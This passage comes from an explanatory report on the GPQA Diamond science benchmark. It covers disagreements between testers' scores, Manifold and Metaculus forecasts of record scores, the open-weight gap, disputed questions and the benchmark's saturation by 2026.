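Choosing one model per developer also left out a clear mismatch. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in how each ran the test. It added that developers often do not publish the instructions they gave the model or the temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary.

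For newer models these choices seem to matter less. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% on Diamond across several sets of instructions and temperatures, and that its scores varied by a similar amount even when nothing was changed. That range is wider than the gap between Barnett's two thresholds and more than twice the margin by which GPT-4.5 missed the higher one. A repeat test could have put GPT-4.5 above 74%, but Barnett's rules counted only the score that OpenAI published first.

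## The market on a 95% score, and what near-perfect scores show

By July 2025 the best published scores on Diamond were close to 90%, above every published expert score. Some traders had begun betting on the year a model would first reach 95%, in Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025). Models reached 95% on Diamond in 2026, but the market's rules require that score on the 448-question main set, and developers and independent testers normally report Diamond scores instead.

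### The terms and the prices

Under the rules, a single system must achieve the score without human help, though it may choose to use tools such as a calculator. A widely cited paper or a public leaderboard must confirm the result. If no system qualifies by 1 January 2030, the market resolves "Not Applicable".

Two copies of the page from Manifold show the prices in March 2026:

| First year at 95% | 7 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
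|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 2026 | 69% | 67% |
| 2027 | 12% | 10% |
| 2028 | 9% | 15% |
| 2029 | 7% | 6% |

Only six people had traded by the later date. Traders normally get their stakes back when a market is cancelled, so they had to consider only the cases in which some model qualified before 2030. The 67% is the chance that it would happen in 2026 in those cases. The overall chance was lower if traders saw any risk that no model would qualify by then.

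The 0.9% for 2025 was wrong, because that year had ended without a qualifying score, but correcting it would have earned a trader less than Ṁ0.01 a share. The page also converted the prices into an average date, 30 January 2027. Traders gave 2027 only a 10% chance, but the possibility of 2028 or 2029 moved the average past the end of 2026.

A score of 95% takes 426 correct answers on the main set and 189 on Diamond. That score may be out of reach on the main set. The GPQA paper's figure of 74% suggests that about 142 of the 546 extended questions are faulty. The first round of filtering removed 98 questions, so even if all of those were faulty, about 44 faulty ones would remain in the main set. A model that answered every sound question correctly and matched the official answer on a quarter of the faulty ones would score about 93%. It could reach 95% only if the 74% figure is too low or if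 models can guess the official answers to faulty questions more often than that.

Vals AI recorded a Diamond score of 95.45%, which matches 189 correct answers, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model from February 2026. According to There's An AI For That, a catalogue of AI products, Google's own figure was 94.3%, about two questions short of the 95% mark.

The market was still open on 25 March, and its later state is unknown. The sensible answer is 2026. The description gives 88.4% as the best score known in July 2025. That is almost certainly a Diamond score, so the creator probably named the main set by mistake, as Barnett had. Someone who bet on a later year because the creator named the 448-question main set would still have a fair complaint.

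### Top scores since late 2025

In November 2025, Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and listed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 88.1%, according to a transcription in timkellogg.me's *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025). OpenRouter (2026), a service that connects software developers to many companies' models, measured the highest score since then, 96.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Date | Model | Score | Measured by |
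|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9% | Google |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2% | OpenAI |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | Google |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 94.4% | OpenAI |
| By 1 September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.2% | Vals AI |
| 19 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.5% | OpenRouter |
| By 27 November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

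The record rose by 3.3 points, or six to seven questions, in the eleven months after GPT-5.2 Pro. It had risen by 28 points in nine months of 2024.

Two testers' scores for the same model can differ by more than that whole rise. Anthropic reported 94.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, while Vals AI measured 90.2%. Even one tester's results vary slightly for no clear reason. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% with its reasoning effort set to "xhigh" and at 96.1% with "max", a difference of less than half a question.

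### Why the best scores no longer separate models

A score of 95% on 198 questions has a standard error of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 198) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. That is only half the error at 77%, but the gaps between the best models have shrunk faster. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of how tests lose their usefulness, examines the scores of the five best models on each test. For Diamond, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) lists scores from 82.9% to 87.7%, a spread of 4.8 points. In Vals AI's table from September 2026, the top five were only 1.5 points apart.

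Comparing two models question by question helps somewhat, because only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong matter. Suppose the best model answers 189 correctly, and a rival misses the same nine questions and five more. If the two were equally able, each of those five would be like a coin toss, and all five would favour the same model one time in 16, which is more often than the usual significance threshold of one in 20. With six extra misses, the chance is one in 32. Even in this favourable case, the test can separate the leader only from models with 183 correct answers (92.4%) or fewer. Fourteen other models in Vals AI's table score above that.

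The order of the top models is also a poor guide to their wider ability. Google made four of the seven highest-scoring models in Vals AI's table. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among AI developers on an index that combines many tests. Part of the mismatch reflects real differences in ability, since the index includes long office tasks at which Google's models may be weaker.

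Faulty questions limit the scores further. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions with deliberate errors, 20 experts reviewed the Diamond questions and their explanations. They disagreed with the question writers on seven of the 198, and *FindTheFlaws* marks those seven as "unreliable". For several of them, one of the original GPQA validators had also expressed doubt. A model that missed all seven and answered the other 191 correctly would score 96.5%, the same as Gemini 4 Argon. That may be a coincidence, and an expert's disagreement doesn't prove the official answer wrong, but the seven disputed questions show how little room for improvement remains.

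*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical check and found a similar number of suspicious questions, but it explains them differently. It flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed because models' answers pointed away from the official one. Weaker models answered these six almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on the same "wrong" option. The paper treats the official answers as correct and attributes the pattern to well-designed wrong options. An incorrect official answer would produce the same pattern, so only an expert's review of each question could settle which explanation is right. The paper flagged 3.6% of the Diamond questions, against 4.6% of all the questions in its audit, which suggests that Diamond is no worse than other tests.

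Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. Artificial Analysis removed it from its index on 4 September 2026 for the same reason, but still publishes results. OpenRouter uses it mainly to check that the services hosting a model work properly. If a model that usually scores 90% suddenly scores lower, the service is more likely to be at fault than the questions.

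Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's work on such tests, says models saturated the test in the winter of 2025, two years after GPQA's release. That is a long time, since many tests now last only months. In its newsletter, Epoch AI recommends that new tests drop at least one feature of older tests: being text-only, quick to complete, easy to mark, or within human experts' ability. Its staff tried one such test by photographing the parts of an IKEA product and asking models at which step of the instructions each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%.

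### Forecasts of the yearly record

Metaculus users forecast each year's top GPQA Diamond score in the question *In the following years, what will be the highest LLM scores*. On 15 October 2025, a list on romeodean's question page showed forecasts of 93% for 2025 and 98.2% for 2026. By 7 November, the page showed 92.8% and 98.1%.

The forecast for 2025 was very accurate. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93.2% in December, within half a point of both figures. Neither Gemini 3 Pro nor GPT-5.2 Pro had come out when the forecast was made, so forecasters could not have copied the answer, as they could in the last days of the 2024 question. OpenAI's best published score for GPT-5 was 88.4% at the time, so they correctly predicted a sizeable jump in the last weeks of the year.

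The forecast of 98.1% for 2026 looks too high. The best model's share of wrong answers was 12.3% at the end of 2024, 6.8% at the end of 2025 and 3.5% in November 2026, so it has almost halved each year. To meet the forecast, it would have to fall from 6.8% to 1.9% in a year, a drop of more than two thirds. That would take 195 correct answers, so a model would have to give the official answer to at least four of the seven questions that *FindTheFlaws* describes as unreliable.

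### The market on open-weight models

Manifold's market *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* resolves YES if the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) is no more than 7 percentage points behind the best model of any kind at the end of 2026. When the market opened, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was 8.3 points behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

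The price was 52% on 20 September 2024, when the market was called *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA* and did not specify Diamond. It had risen to 60% in Manifold's copy of 10 July 2025, by which time a trader had reported a gap of 4.2 points. Another trader later reported a gap of 11.1 points between Grok 4 and the open-weight Kimi 2. That may be why the price had fallen to 49% by 30 October.

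In September 2024, a trader pointed out that if GPQA saturated, the market would "almost always resolve yes". The arithmetic supports this. If the best model gets a share *e* of the questions wrong and the best open-weight model gets *k* times as many wrong, the gap between them is (*k* − 1) × *e*. The gap therefore shrinks as *e* shrinks, even if *k* stays the same. With *e* at 3.5%, an open-weight model could make three times as many mistakes as the leader and still be within 7 points.

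The leader's advantage over open-weight models has already shrunk in points but grown when measured by mistakes. In the market's original example, the open-weight model trailed the leader by 8.3 points and made 1.2 times as many mistakes. In Vals AI's table, Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis lists among the leading open-weight models, scores 92.9% to the leader's 95.5%. It trails by only 2.5 points but makes almost 1.6 times as many mistakes.

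A YES resolution is therefore very likely, but it would not mean that open-weight models had caught up with closed ones. Epoch AI found that, across many tests, open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026. The gap in ability was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### What beating the experts meant

In September 2024, OpenAI announced that o1 had beaten its PhD experts. It added that this did not make the model "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. This caveat is correct but not very informative, since "some problems" could mean little more than the 198 questions in the test.

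Burnham gave a more useful rule on an Epoch AI podcast, which is that a model that does well on a test can generally do similar tasks. For GPQA, those tasks are self-contained science questions at graduate level, including ones that require an expert. The test was not designed to measure how much this helps a working scientist. Burnham made an exception for models that had trained on the test itself. That is hard to rule out for GPQA because its questions are public, and OpenRouter warns that some may end up in training data.

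Tom Adamczewski, an Epoch AI engineer who develops such tests, replied that it is hard to say which tasks are similar enough. GPQA's design makes the category narrower than "graduate-level science" suggests, because its questions are multiple-choice with known answers, while researchers often work on problems without knowing whether an answer exists.

Adamczewski also admitted that in 2020 they would have expected models that could answer such questions to have "much, much bigger effects" on the economy and society than had appeared when models scored around 50%. Adamczewski put some of this down to naivety, but also suspected a lasting problem, that long real-world tasks may be too complex to reduce to something a test can score.

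Burnham answered that the effects had been large, because investors had put enormous sums into AI and consumers were spending more and more on it. In his view, people may have been wrong mostly about the form and speed of the change. The consumer spending is the stronger evidence, because investment reflects what people expect AI to do. Adamczewski's example is also weak evidence about beating experts, since 50% was GPT-4o's level, almost 20 points below the experts OpenAI recruited. Models that score above 95% are a fairer test of that prediction.

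GDP.pdf, one of the tests that Artificial Analysis added to its index when it dropped Diamond, suggests a reason for the gap between scores and usefulness. The test, made by the data company Surge AI, requires models to draw conclusions from long professional documents. GPT-6 Astra scores 33.2% on it. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion, and the 100 documents have 1,275 criteria in total, or about 13 each. If each document has one task, a model with a 92% chance of meeting each criterion would complete only about a third of the tasks. An error rate that looks small on separate questions can therefore make a model fail most long tasks that require it to get many things right.

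Another criticism is that GPQA does not measure reasoning. The website From the New World argues that the test measures highly specific expertise and the ability to retrieve information, because Rein's team selected questions that capable people from other fields could not answer. The questions do require specialist knowledge, but that knowledge is not always enough to answer them. One example published by Vals AI gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would make them clearly distinguishable. The solver must know that a short-lived state has an imprecise energy, calculate the imprecision from the lifetime, and compare it with the options.

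Tests of the same model with and without extended reasoning offer better evidence, because the model's stored knowledge should be about the same in both. Vals AI's table includes several such pairs:

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 75.3% | +7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 70.0% | 76.3% | +6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | +6.3 |
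| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 80.3% | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 81.6% | 76.5% | −5.1 |

Four of these five models scored higher when they reasoned for longer, which would be surprising if GPQA tested only retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower, for no obvious reason. All five got most of their score without extended reasoning, as the critics would expect, but Vals AI's prompt tells every model to reason step by step, so even the scores without extended reasoning do not measure recall alone.
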